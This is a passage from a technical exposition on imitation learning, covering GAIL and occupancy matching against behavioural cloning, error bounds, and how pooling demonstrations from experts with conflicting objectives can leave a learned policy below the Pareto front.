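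| Any negative cost, with a penalty that depends on the expert's data | Jensen–Shannon divergence (GAIL) |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions are, on average, from the midpoint between them. It is zero only if they are identical, so GAIL can in principle match an expert exactly. The feature-based methods can't do this without a well-chosen list of features. The first row also requires an exact match, but Ho and Ermon explain that it is useless in practice because a finite set of recordings misses most state-action pairs in a large environment, and a learner that matched the recordings exactly would never visit those pairs.

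### What a mismatch can cost

Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. Since returns are linear in the occupancy measure, the learner's loss on any objective $i$ is

$$J_i(\pi_E)-J_i(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)-\mu^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\,r_i(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Both measures sum to 1, so the positive differences add up to $\delta$ and the negative ones to $-\delta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is largest when the reward is 1 wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and 0 everywhere else, which gives the inequality. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) proves the corresponding bound of $2R_{\max}\delta/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$.

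The distance $\delta$ also determines how well a discriminator can tell the learner from the expert. If half of its examples come from each, the best possible discriminator is right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. When $\gamma=0.99$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of 100 requires $\delta\le 0.01$, so even the best discriminator would be right at most 50.5 per cent of the time. If it could be right 60 per cent of the time, the loss might be as large as 20.

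GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence is a weaker measure, because $\delta$ can be as large as the square root of twice its value. With a divergence of 0.02, $\delta$ can still be 0.2.

### Why a linear bound does not make matching better

In their 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues compare cloning and GAIL directly. For cloning, the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's actions in the expert's states. For GAIL, it is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. The bound is quadratic in the horizon for cloning and linear for GAIL, but Xu and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't establish that GAIL is better overall.

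Their three-state task, in which only the first choice matters, shows why. The clone's average action error is 0.0005, but its occupancy measure differs from the expert's by 0.05 because a wrong first choice affects the rest of the run. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a horizon of 100, the quadratic bound is 2 × 0.0005 × 100² = 10, and the linear bound is 2 × 0.05 × 100 = 10. The clone's true loss is 9.9. The two bounds are equal because the linear bound has one fewer factor of 100 but uses an error 100 times as large.

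Matching has an advantage over cloning only if the learner can make the occupancy error much smaller than cloning's action error multiplied by the horizon. That depends on the data, the environment and the optimiser.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains where the factors of the horizon come from. It treats imitation as a game in which an adversary picks, from a class of functions, the one on which learner and expert differ most. The functions can be rewards or action values. An action value is the expected total reward after taking an action and then following a given policy. If the class contains the function that corresponds to the true reward, a learner that does well against every function in the class also does well on the true reward. In the table, $\epsilon$ is the average error per step in the game, $H$ is the number of steps and $u$ is the recoverability,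 here taken over all the reward functions the learner considers.

| What the game compares | In whose states | What the learner needs | Examples | Loss at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Each policy's own | Recordings and the environment | GAIL | $\epsilon H$ |
| Values if the learner continues | The expert's | Recordings only | Cloning | $\epsilon H^2$ |
| Values if the expert continues | The learner's | The environment and an expert to ask | DAgger | $\epsilon uH$ |

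A mismatch in reward at one step can change the total reward by at most the reward for that step. A mismatch in action value can change it by as much as the reward for the rest of the run, which is why cloning has a second factor of $H$. If the expert can quickly recover from any mistake, the mismatch can change the total by only $u$.

Swamy and colleagues add that matching rewards does not necessarily prevent compounding errors when mistakes are irreversible. They construct a task in which a learner with an action error of $\kappa$ loses reward on the order of $\kappa H^2$, regardless of how it was trained. To keep its reward-matching error at $\epsilon$, the learner must reduce its action error to about $\epsilon/H$, so it must make fewer mistakes as the task gets longer.

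### How many recordings matching needs

One recorded visit to a state is enough to learn what a deterministic expert does there. Estimating how often the expert visits the state takes more data, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Matching is therefore at a disadvantage when recordings are plentiful. For a task with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a learner that matches the recorded frequencies has a loss of order $H\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/N}$, compared with $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$ for cloning.

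The best known method in this setting, MIMIC-MD (Rajaraman and colleagues, 2020), combines the two. It copies the expert in every recorded state and uses matching only to choose actions in the others. Because the transition probabilities are known, it can calculate exactly what the expert does in runs that stay within recorded states. It has to estimate the expert's behavior only in runs that leave them, which by any given step make up at most a fraction of order $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$. The sampling error on this fraction is of order $|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{H}/N$ per step, or $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$ over the whole run. The table evaluates the three formulas for 100 states and 100 steps, ignoring constant factors, so only the pattern is meaningful.

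| Recordings | Cloning | Matching recorded frequencies | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, prove that no method can improve on the factor $H^{3/2}$ in general once there are three or more states. They also find that knowing the expert is optimal for the true reward helps. In tasks with three states and a reward only at the end, a learner that uses this knowledge has a loss of order $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors, at any horizon. Without it, no method can guarantee even $\sqrt{H}/N$ with high probability. A Pareto-optimal expert is optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives, so the faster rate applies to that weighted sum. It is less clear whether the faster rate extends to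 larger tasks.

The cloning column assumes an expert who may act differently in the same state at different steps. If the expert ignores the step number, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning is 5.8 out of 100 with 10,000 recordings and two actions, so matching no longer has an obvious advantage.

More recent theory makes the comparison depend on which is simpler, the expert's policy or the reward. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), cloning a deterministic expert to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon$ recordings. An adversarial learner that also builds a model of the environment takes $\log\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}/\epsilon^2$, where $\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}$ measures the size of the class of reward functions. Suppose $\log|\Pi|$ is 5,000 and $\log\mathcal{N}_{\mathcal{R}}$ is 50, as might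 be the case if a complicated policy serves a simple goal. For $\epsilon=0.1$, cloning needs 50,000 recordings and the adversarial method 5,000. For $\epsilon=0.001$, cloning needs 5 million and the adversarial method 50 million. (If the environment is deterministic, the adversarial rate improves to $1/\epsilon$, apart from an optimisation error.)

Two methods with the same error bound can also need different amounts of data. AdVIL, a recordings-only algorithm from Swamy and colleagues' paper, has the same bound as cloning, $\epsilon H^2$. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) shows that a closely related method, SPOIL, needs a clearly different number of recordings than cloning does.

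### Where matching falls short in practice

A discriminator can correct only the differences it can represent. In the extreme case described by Xu and colleagues, it can output only constants, so every policy appears to match the expert perfectly. Their bound for GAIL therefore includes a coefficient that measures how large a combination of discriminator functions is needed to represent the true reward. A richer discriminator lowers this coefficient but is more likely to fit chance patterns in the recordings. In their experiments, a moderate penalty on how steeply the discriminator's output changes worked better than a strong penalty or none. With several objectives, each has its own coefficient, and the bound gives no guarantee for an objective that the discriminator can't express.

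Optimisation can also stall early in training, when the learner often visits states that the expert never visited. Zhu and colleagues explain that a Jensen–Shannon discriminator can then distinguish the learner's visits from the expert's so easily that its output hardly responds to small improvements in the policy, which leaves the learner with little guidance. Wasserstein distances measure how far visits would have to move to turn one occupancy measure into the other, so they still shrink as the learner gets closer to the expert.

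Even with a perfect discriminator, the learner still faces a hard search problem. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree in which every action leads to a new state and the expert always takes the last branch. With two actions and 30 steps, a learner that matches rewards must search among about a billion possible runs. With cloning, the learner chooses between two branches at each of the 30 levels, for a total of 60 options.

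The search also requires many steps in the environment. GAIL needed about as many as the algorithm that trained the expert on the true rewards. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning to save time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that this much trial and error can be risky on physical machines and take a lot of computation in simulation.

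In experiments on simulated bodies, matching generally works better than cloning when recordings are scarce. Ho and Ermon tested nine control tasks with recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. With enough data, cloning performed satisfactorily on four of these tasks, but it never exceeded 60 per cent on a simulated humanoid, where GAIL equalled the expert with every dataset size. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer recordings than GAIL. The two feature-based methods did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged walker.

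Xu and colleagues gave each method only three expert runs on three locomotion tasks and varied the effective horizon through the discount factor. Cloning fell behind GAIL as the horizon grew, but they report that it was competitive when it had many expert runs. Swamy and colleagues found that cloning recovered the best policy on both of their main tasks with enough data, but their own reward-matching method needed far less data on HalfCheetah.

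The more recent *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports a large advantage for an adversarial method called DAIL, which scored between 0.88 and 1.72 on four locomotion tasks, while cloning scored between 0.04 and 0.23. IQ-Learn, which avoids the adversarial game by learning action values directly, had a lower average score than cloning on each task, although the difference on Walker2d was within the margin of error. Methods that use the environment therefore don't always beat cloning, and their results depend heavily on the algorithm.

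### A near-Pareto policy without knowing the objectives

Suppose the expert is Pareto-optimal, rewards on every objective lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's occupancy measure is within $\delta$ of the expert's. The learner then falls at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ below the expert on every objective, so it is an ε-Pareto policy with $\varepsilon=\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Matching the occupancy measure doesn't require knowing the objectives, their number or how the expert weighs them. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, ε is 1 out of a possible return of 100, for any number of objectives. The learner also can't exceed the expert by more than ε on any objective, so its return vector can't move far along the front.

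If the expert's policy is dominated, a policy that closely matches it is dominated too, or nearly so. A learner that matched the "Fast" driver exactly would leave the road ten times a second. Syed and colleagues' learner avoided this because it knew the three rewards and only had to do at least as well as the expert on each. Pure occupancy matching gives up that chance of improvement, but its guarantee extends to objectives that nobody has written down.

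The guarantee covers only objectives that add up step by step. A courier who drives fast on half of all days and slowly on the others can have the same occupancy measure as one who switches between fast and slow within each day. Their average delivery times are the same, but the first courier's times vary much more from day to day. A customer who cares about the worst day would prefer the second courier, but no occupancy-matching method can distinguish the two.

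## Pooled demonstrations: averaging experts who disagree

Most large collections of demonstrations come from many people. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues note that developers of language models and robots commonly merge all the recordings and train a single model on them. Pooled cloning is behavioural cloning on this merged data. If the experts want different things, the resulting policy can fall below the Pareto front even with unlimited recordings and no copying mistakes, because it averages the experts, and an average of good policies need not be a good policy.

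### Three kinds of averaging

"Averaging" two policies can mean three things. Episode mixing picks one expert at random before each episode and follows that expert throughout. Occupancy averaging uses the memoryless policy whose occupancy measure is the mean of the experts' occupancy measures. Equal averaging takes the unweighted mean of the experts' action probabilities in every state, regardless of how often each expert visits it.

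In the fork game, expert A always heads for the exit at L and expert B for the exit at R, and every move from the fork has a 0.1 chance of ending the episode without reward. Episode mixing with a fair coin gives an expected return of (0.455, 0.455), the mean of (0.91, 0) and (0, 0.91).

Occupancy averaging takes the mean of how often the two experts choose each action in each state. A leaves at L 0.91 times per episode and B never does, so the mean is 0.455. B goes back from L 0.1 times per episode and A never does, so that mean is 0.05. The averaged policy therefore leaves at L with probability 0.455/0.505, or about 0.90. It leaves at R with the same probability, and at the fork it goes left half the time. Its return is again (0.455, 0.455), because returns are linear in the occupancy measure.

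Under equal averaging, the player exits on only half of its visits to L and R. If $f$ is the expected number of visits to the fork, L and R each receive $0.1+0.45f$ visits, and half of these lead back to the fork. So $f = 0.8+0.1+0.45f$, which gives $f$ of about 1.64. The player uses each exit an average of 0.418 times per episode and earns (0.418, 0.418).

| | Chance of leaving at L or R | Visits to the fork per episode | Return vector |
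|---|---|---|---|
| Episode mixing | 0 or 1, depending on the expert | 0.9 | (0.455, 0.455) |
| Occupancy averaging | 0.90 | 0.9 | (0.455, 0.455) |
| Equal averaging | 0.5 | 1.64 | (0.418, 0.418) |
| Coin toss at the fork, then leave | 1 | 0.8 | (0.46, 0.46) |

The bottom row is on the Pareto front and beats all three averages. In each row, the two returns add up to the chance of reaching any exit, which is 1 minus 0.1 times the expected number of visits to the fork. Equal averaging does badly because the player keeps walking back.

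Equal averaging can even be worse than every expert on every objective. Suppose leaving at L gives (1, 0.89) and leaving at R gives (0.89, 1). Expert A still goes back from R, because a 0.9 chance of 1 is better than a certain 0.89, so both experts act as before and remain Pareto-optimal. The expected returns are now (0.91, 0.81) for A and (0.81, 0.91) for B. Occupancy averaging gives (0.86, 0.86), but equal averaging gives only (0.79, 0.79), so both experts dominate it.

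### What pooled cloning converges to

Suppose expert $\ell$ supplies a share $\alpha_\ell$ of the data, and its state-action pairs follow its occupancy measure $\mu^{\pi_\ell}$. With unlimited data, the frequency of each pair in the merged dataset is

$$\bar\mu(s,a)=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,\mu^{\pi_\ell}(s,a).$$

If the policy is an unrestricted table, with separate action probabilities for each state, cloning reproduces the recorded action frequencies, as it does with one expert:

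$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\bar\mu(s,a')}.$$

This is the formula that recovers a policy from its occupancy measure, but it applies only if $\bar\mu$ satisfies the flow equation. Each expert's own measure does. Multiply its flow equation by $\alpha_\ell$ and add up over the experts. The shares sum to 1, so the term for the start states is unchanged, and $\bar\mu$ replaces $\mu^{\pi_\ell}$ everywhere else. The merged measure therefore satisfies the flow equation, and by Syed and colleagues' result it is the occupancy measure of $\pi_{\text{out}}$. Because returns are linear in the occupancy measure,

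$$J(\pi_{\text{out}})=\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell\,J(\pi_\ell).$$

Pooled cloning thus averages the experts' occupancy measures, and its expected return is the weighted mean of the experts' returns. With unlimited data and an unrestricted tabular policy, the clone does at least as well on each objective as the worst expert on that objective. The proof requires that all the experts face the same start distribution and transition probabilities. In tasks where episodes end, the weights are the experts' shares of episodes, not recorded steps, so an expert who takes more steps per episode doesn't get more weight.

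The policy averages two experts equally if the data contain as many answers from one as from the other in every state. This would happen if both experts labelled all the states in every round of DAgger. In the fork game, A would then label L as often as B does, although A leaves from L in most episodes and B rarely visits it. With unlimited labels, the policy would earn (0.418, 0.418), which is less than a clone trained on the experts' pooled ordinary recordings would earn. Asking the experts for more help can therefore make the policy worse if they disagree about the goal.

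Experts on the Pareto front can disagree without either being wrong, so combining experts makes more sense when they share a goal but differ in skill. If those experts disagree, at least one may be wrong, and a good rule for combining them can favour the better answer. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes methods that merge the actions of experts with complementary specialisations into a "meta-expert".

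### When the mean lies on the front

The mean of several experts' returns lies on the Pareto front if the experts share an optimal face, a flat piece of the front where the same weights make all of them optimal. Otherwise, it lies below the front. Lu and colleagues proved that any point on the front maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. The mean's weighted score is the average of the experts' scores, so if the mean is on the front, that average equals the maximum. No expert can score above the maximum, so every expert must attain it.

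In the fork game, two of the deterministic policies on the front always leave at L and R but differ at the fork. Both are optimal when the objectives have equal weight, and pooling their recordings gives the coin-tossing policy, which is also on the front. But expert A is optimal only if the first objective's weight is at least 0.526, and expert B only if it is at most 0.474. No weighting makes both optimal, so pooling their recordings in any proportion gives a policy below the front.

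Equal averaging is also safe if the experts share an optimal face and each acts optimally in every state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that a policy remains optimal for a set of weights if, in every state, it chooses only among actions that are optimal for those weights. The averaged policy's trade-off may differ from the mean of the experts' trade-offs, but it stays on the face.

How far below the front can the mean fall? Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that there is a task and a policy $\pi^*$ such that, on every objective $i$,

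$$J_i(\pi^*)\ge J_i(\pi_{\text{out}})+\frac{1}{3(1-\gamma)}.$$

One example task has a single state and three actions, with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5/6, 5/6). One expert always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. Both are Pareto-optimal, because each takes the only action with the highest reward on one objective. If each expert supplies half the data, the pooled clone takes the first two actions half the time each. For $\gamma=0.99$, its expected discounted return is (50, 50). A policy that always takes the third action gets (83.3, 83.3), so the clone falls short by 33.3 on each objective, a third of the maximum possible return of 100.

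All three kinds of averaging have the same expected return in this task. Errors also can't compound, because no action leads to an unfamiliar state. The gap can be larger, since the third action could give a reward of almost 1 on both objectives without dominating either expert. It can grow further with more objectives. Suppose ten experts each take an action that gives a reward of 1 on their own objective and 0 on the other nine. The pooled clone has an expected reward of 0.1 on every objective, while a compromise action could give 0.99 on all ten.

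A learner with only the recordings could not have found the third action, because neither expert takes it and the recordings don't contain rewards. It could have stayed on the front by copying one of the experts, but a user who needs both objectives may well prefer the clone's (50, 50) to either expert's (100, 0) or (0, 100). For a user who cares about a weighted sum of the objectives, the clone's score is the mean of the experts' scores, so at least one expert does at least as well as the clone. A policy is dominated if another policy is better for everyone, even if no expert demonstrated that other policy.

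### Pooled cloning in three grid worlds

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested pooled cloning in three simulated environments. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine loses a point for every step, and the more valuable treasures lie further away. In Resource Gathering, the player collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. In the Slippery Y-Maze, one branch ends in gold and the other in a gem. Every action in the maze's stem has a 10 per cent chance of killing the player. In each environment, two experts supplied the recordings, each maximising a single objective.

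The clone's distance from the front is the largest margin by which some mixture of Pareto-optimal policies beats it on all objectives at once. This margin is a fraction of each objective's range along the front, averaged over 100 trials. In all three environments, separate clones of the two experts reached the front as the data grew, but pooled cloning did not.

In Deep Sea Treasure, they also compared the pooled clone with the nearest policy on the front, which randomises in a single state, where it chooses between one treasure and the next. They describe the clone as randomising uniformly in every state where the experts differ.

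Uniform randomising is equal averaging, but with enough data an unrestricted clone should converge to occupancy averaging. If one expert visits a state nine times as often as the other, the clone should follow that expert there nine times out of ten. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say that the outcome depends on whether training optimises whole trajectories or single states. That choice shouldn't matter for a memoryless policy, because the two log-likelihoods differ only by terms that the policy can't change. The experts may visit the divergent states about equally often, or "uniformly" may be a loose description, but the paper doesn't establish which.

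The difference can be large in the Y-Maze. Its stem has 20 cells, each branch has 10, and episodes start in a random cell. Ignoring the very slight discounting, each expert earns 0.673 on its own objective and nothing on the other, so occupancy averaging earns (0.336, 0.336). The point (0.349, 0.349) is on the front, and the player can reach it by choosing a branch at random at the fork and never turning back. Occupancy averaging falls short of this by about 2 per cent of the range. Equal averaging makes the player wander back and forth in the branches, so it earns only (0.231, 0.231) and falls short by about 18 per cent.

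The experts in the Y-Maze must differ in the branches as well as at the fork, because otherwise the clone would choose a branch once, walk to its end, and earn a return on the Pareto front. An expert that seeks only gold turns back when it starts in the gem branch, while the other expert walks on. A pooled clone copies both, so it sometimes turns back in either branch and risks death again when it crosses the fork. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues instead attribute the clone's failure to dithering at the fork, which they describe as the only state where the experts differ.

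The experiments confirm that pooling can leave a clone below the front in tasks with several states. They don't show how common or large the loss is in practice, because each dataset came from two experts with extreme and opposite priorities. Experts with more similar priorities might share an optimal face or nearly share one.

### Matching the merged data exactly

An occupancy-matching method such as GAIL can avoid much of the compounding error, but when the recordings come from several experts, its target is the merged measure $\bar\mu$. Matching $\bar\mu$ exactly eliminates compounding error, but the expected return is still the dominated weighted mean of the experts' returns, as it is for pooled cloning with unlimited data. If the method misses $\bar\mu$ by a total variation distance of $\delta$, its return on every objective is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of that mean.

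In the one-state task, GAIL could try the third action any number of times. But the recordings never contain this action, so the discriminator would classify it as the learner's and assign it the highest possible cost. Training would push the policy away from the action that is better on both objectives. Syed and colleagues' learner, which is given the rewards, would always take the third action instead of matching the experts' average.

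The losses from copying errors and from averaging experts need different remedies. More recordings, access to the environment or questions to a single expert can reduce copying errors, but they don't change the mean of the experts' returns. To avoid the loss from averaging, a learner has to stop treating the merged data as one expert's work, for example by splitting it by expert.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking divergences

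Researchers sometimes try to avoid a poor compromise by changing how they measure the distance between the learner and the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives different results depending on the order of its arguments:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar\mu\,\|\,\mu^\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\bar\mu(s,a)\log\frac{\bar\mu(s,a)}{\mu^\pi(s,a)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi\,\|\,\bar\mu)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\log\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\bar\mu(s,a)}.$$

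The forward KL divergence is mode-covering: it becomes infinite unless the learner gives some probability to every behaviour in the data. Cloning minimises a divergence of this kind between action probabilities. The reverse KL divergence becomes infinite if the learner does anything that the data lack, but it is mode-seeking, because the learner can ignore one behaviour in the data and concentrate on another.

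Both divergences are zero if the learner's occupancy measure equals $\bar\mu$ and positive otherwise. An unrestricted policy can match $\bar\mu$ exactly, so minimizing either divergence gives the same solution, as does minimizing GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence. Changing the divergence may make training easier, but it can change the solution, and therefore its return, only if the policy class can't represent the mixture.

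For example, suppose half the drivers in a dataset steer about 10 degrees to the left of an obstacle and half about 10 degrees to the right, with a standard deviation of 1 degree in each group. The learner's policy must be a single bell curve. The table compares two such policies.

| The learner's steering angle | Mode-covering divergence | Mode-seeking divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Centred straight ahead, standard deviation 10 degrees | 1.6 | 18 |
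| Centred 10 degrees to the right, standard deviation 1 degree | 99 | 0.7 |

Minimising the mode-covering divergence favours the wide curve, and a policy that follows it steers within 5 degrees of the obstacle about 38 per cent of the time. The narrow curve, which matches only the drivers who went right, does better under the mode-seeking divergence. If the two groups of drivers have different priorities, copying one group may keep the learner on the front, but the user can't choose which group it copies.

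Mode-seeking is less reliable when the learner chooses separately in each state, because it may follow A in one state and B in another. In the fork game, a player who goes left at the fork like A, but goes back at L and leaves at R like B, earns only (0, 0.1).

Optimal transport distances also require choosing a cost function, which measures how far apart two actions are. Zhu and colleagues note that this choice determines what an algorithm treats as similar. Suppose the driving policy has to output one fixed angle. If the cost is the difference in degrees, every angle between the two groups is on average 10 degrees from the recordings, so driving into the obstacle scores as well as passing it. If the cost is the squared difference, driving into the obstacle scores best.

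A more flexible policy class prevents the collision. In 2022, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues presented Behavior Transformer, a model for human demonstrations that contain several distinct behaviors. It sorts continuous actions into a limited number of groups, predicts a group and then adds a correction to get a precise action. Such a model can learn that drivers pass on the left or on the right but never in the middle. That may be enough if the drivers share a goal, but if their goals conflict, modeling the merged data more accurately brings the learner closer to the mean of their returns, which may still be below the front.

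### Who is acting?

Merged recordings usually aren't labelled by expert, and a memoryless policy can't infer from the current state which expert is acting. In the fork game, occupancy averaging visits every state-action pair as often as episode mixing does, but it produces different episodes. A player might start at L, go back as B would, then turn left at the fork and leave at L as A would. About 8 per cent of episodes under occupancy averaging combine actions of both experts, compared with about 43 per cent under equal averaging and none under episode mixing.

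In the one-state task, almost every episode from a pooled clone mixes both experts' actions. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps without discounting, and the experts earn (100, 0) and (0, 100). The clone picks either expert's action with equal probability, independently at each step, so its return is usually near (50, 50), with a standard deviation of 5 on each objective. Episode mixing has the same expected return.

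Whether the blend is a problem depends on how the user values returns across episodes. Some users care about the average return over many episodes, so we average the returns and then compute the utility. Others need a good result in each episode, so we compute the utility of each episode and then average. The table compares three users in the 100-step task, where $x$ and $y$ are the returns on the two objectives.

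| The user's utility | Utility of the average return | Average utility per episode, episode mixing | Average utility per episode, pooled clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each, $(x+y)/2$ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The worse of the two, $\min(x,y)$ | 50 | 0 | 46 |
| The better of the two, $\max(x,y)$ | 50 | 100 | 54 |

The order of averaging makes no difference to a user whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. Of the other two users, one needs both objectives in every episode and prefers the blend, while the other is happy with either and prefers a learner that commits to one style. As with the two couriers, the occupancy measures are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between them.

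A policy with memory can learn to commit. Given the history $h$ of an episode, a clone with unlimited data predicts

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_\ell \mathbb{P}(\ell\mid h)\,\pi_\ell(a\mid s),$$

where $\mathbb{P}(\ell\mid h)$ is the probability that expert $\ell$ produced that history and $s$ is the current state. In the fork game, A and B differ in every state, so one action is enough to identify the expert. The clone chooses its first action in the proportions of the data and then follows the same expert for the rest of the episode. This reproduces episode mixing, so the expected return is still (0.455, 0.455). Memory prevents the blending of styles within an episode, but it doesn't move the average onto the front.

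Recovering the experts' identities from the recordings would let the user choose between the experts. A learner can find the states where experts disagree by looking for states with more than one recorded action, but it also has to work out which of these actions came from the same expert, which Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call the binding problem.

They solve this with a graph. Each recorded action in a divergent state is a point, and a line joins two points if both actions occur in the same trajectory. In the fork game, an episode where A starts at R, goes back, turns left and leaves at L links all three of A's actions. Once every expert's actions are linked, the graph has one separate connected piece for each expert.

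If there are $K$ divergent states and each necessary link appears in a sample with probability at least $p$, the chance that an expert's actions remain unlinked after $N$ samples is at most $(K-1)(1-p)^N$. With 10 divergent states and $p=0.01$, this bound is about 6 per cent for 500 samples and 0.04 per cent for 1,000. The calculation assumes that links appear independently and that the recordings keep the steps of each trajectory together. With three or more experts, the method also requires that no two of them take the same action in a divergent state. A shared action would join their pieces of the graph and make them look like one expert. Removing this requirement leads to an NP-hard graph problem, for which no efficient general algorithm is known.

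### Experts who act at the same time

So far, only one expert has acted in each episode. In traffic or a team game, several experts act at once, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. The usual standard for such a group is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from this standard, as the most that any single player could gain by such a change.

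*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that copies of experts in a Nash equilibrium are also in equilibrium if the copies match the experts' state-action occupancy measure exactly and the experts visit every state. The occupancy measure then determines the policy in every state, so the copies are identical to the experts.

If the experts leave some states unvisited, the Nash gap can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ even after exact matching, which is as large as the horizon allows. Bergerault and colleagues show this by adapting a 2024 result by Tang and colleagues. Unvisited states do no harm to a single learner that matches exactly, because it never reaches them either, but in a game another player can lead it there. Suppose a driver never cuts in because the driver behind would refuse to make room. The recordings contain no example of cutting in, so a copy of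 the driver behind may always give way. The driver in front can then gain by cutting in every time, even though the copies together visit the same states and take the same actions as the experts.

Matching how often the experts visit each state, but not their actions, can fail even if the experts visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states and two players. The experts always take matching actions and earn an average of 2/3 per step. In the learned policies, the second player always takes the other action. These policies visit the three states equally often, as the experts do, but earn −1 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the second player could gain at least 167 by switching back to the expert's policy, where the largest possible gap is 200.

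A copying error in one rarely visited state can change another player's best response in every state, so a low average error doesn't guarantee a small Nash gap. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the rewards and transitions are known.

Cloning does have a useful guarantee if each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the other players do. For $n$ players, the Nash gap is then at most

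$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average copying error of any player, measured as the summed absolute difference between action probabilities in the states the experts visit. With two players, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.0001$, the bound is 4. The driver who avoids cutting in doesn't satisfy this condition, because the best choice depends on whether the driver behind would make room.

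## Shared and divergent states: splitting demonstrations by where experts differ

Training a separate clone on each expert's recordings avoids the loss from averaging, because each clone then copies one policy on the Pareto front. But it needs a lot of data. A clone learns nothing about states that its own dataset lacks, so every expert has to cover the whole state space alone. Suppose a deterministic expert supplies $N_\ell$ state-action pairs, each an independent sample from its occupancy measure, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The clone's expected loss on every objective is then at most

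$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{e(1-\gamma)^2N_\ell},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $e$ is about 2.718. With 1,000 states and $\gamma=0.9$, the highest possible return is 10. The bound is about 0.37 for 100,000 pairs and 3.7 for 10,000.

Collecting all this data separately is wasteful if the experts mostly agree. A fast driver and a cautious driver both stop at red lights, so a recording of either one shows what to do there. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), pools the experts' recordings in common states, where all the experts choose the same action, and keeps them separate in divergent states, where at least two choose different actions.

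### The Pareto path theorem

The shape of the Pareto front partly explains why experts with different priorities agree in most states. Two deterministic Pareto-optimal policies are neighbours if, for some choice of weights, the returns with the highest weighted sum are exactly those on the line segment between the two policies' returns. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that if two neighbours A and B differ in $k$ states, we can turn A into B in $k$ steps, changing the action in one state at a time, and every policy along the way is Pareto-optimal. They call this sequence a Pareto path.

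The proof scalarises the objectives, combining them into a single reward with the weights that make A and B neighbours. Both policies maximise this reward, so both choose an optimal action for it in every state. Any policy that takes A's action in some states and B's in the others also chooses optimally everywhere, so it maximises the same reward. Its return therefore lies on the segment between A's and B's. No point on this segment dominates another, because neither end dominates the other. A return elsewhere can't dominate one on the segment either, because its weighted sum would have to be at least as high, and only returns on the segment reach that maximum.

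A policy can have the highest possible return and still act badly in a state it never reaches. This can't happen if every state can be a start state, as in the fork game. Otherwise, the theorem still holds if we change the policy's actions first in the states that A never visits, then in those that both policies visit, and finally in those that only A visits. Every policy on the path then reaches only states where its action is optimal.

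In the fork game, each edge of the front is a path of one step. To make a longer path, we can split R into two identical states, R1 and R2, which the player reaches half as often as R. Expert A goes back from both, while its neighbour leaves at both. A policy that leaves only at R1 earns (0.865, 0.05), halfway along the edge from (0.91, 0) to (0.82, 0.1).

The theorem extends Li and colleagues' finding that neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in only one state. If two policies differ in several states, blending their action probabilities usually traces a curve, which can't be an edge of a polytope. The exceptions come from exact ties, like the one between R1 and R2. Ties are common in grid worlds, where two routes often have the same length, but they would be very unlikely if rewards and transition probabilities were random numbers. The path theorem covers cases like the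 one Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found in Deep Sea Treasure, where two corners of the front break the one-state rule because several policies earn the same return.

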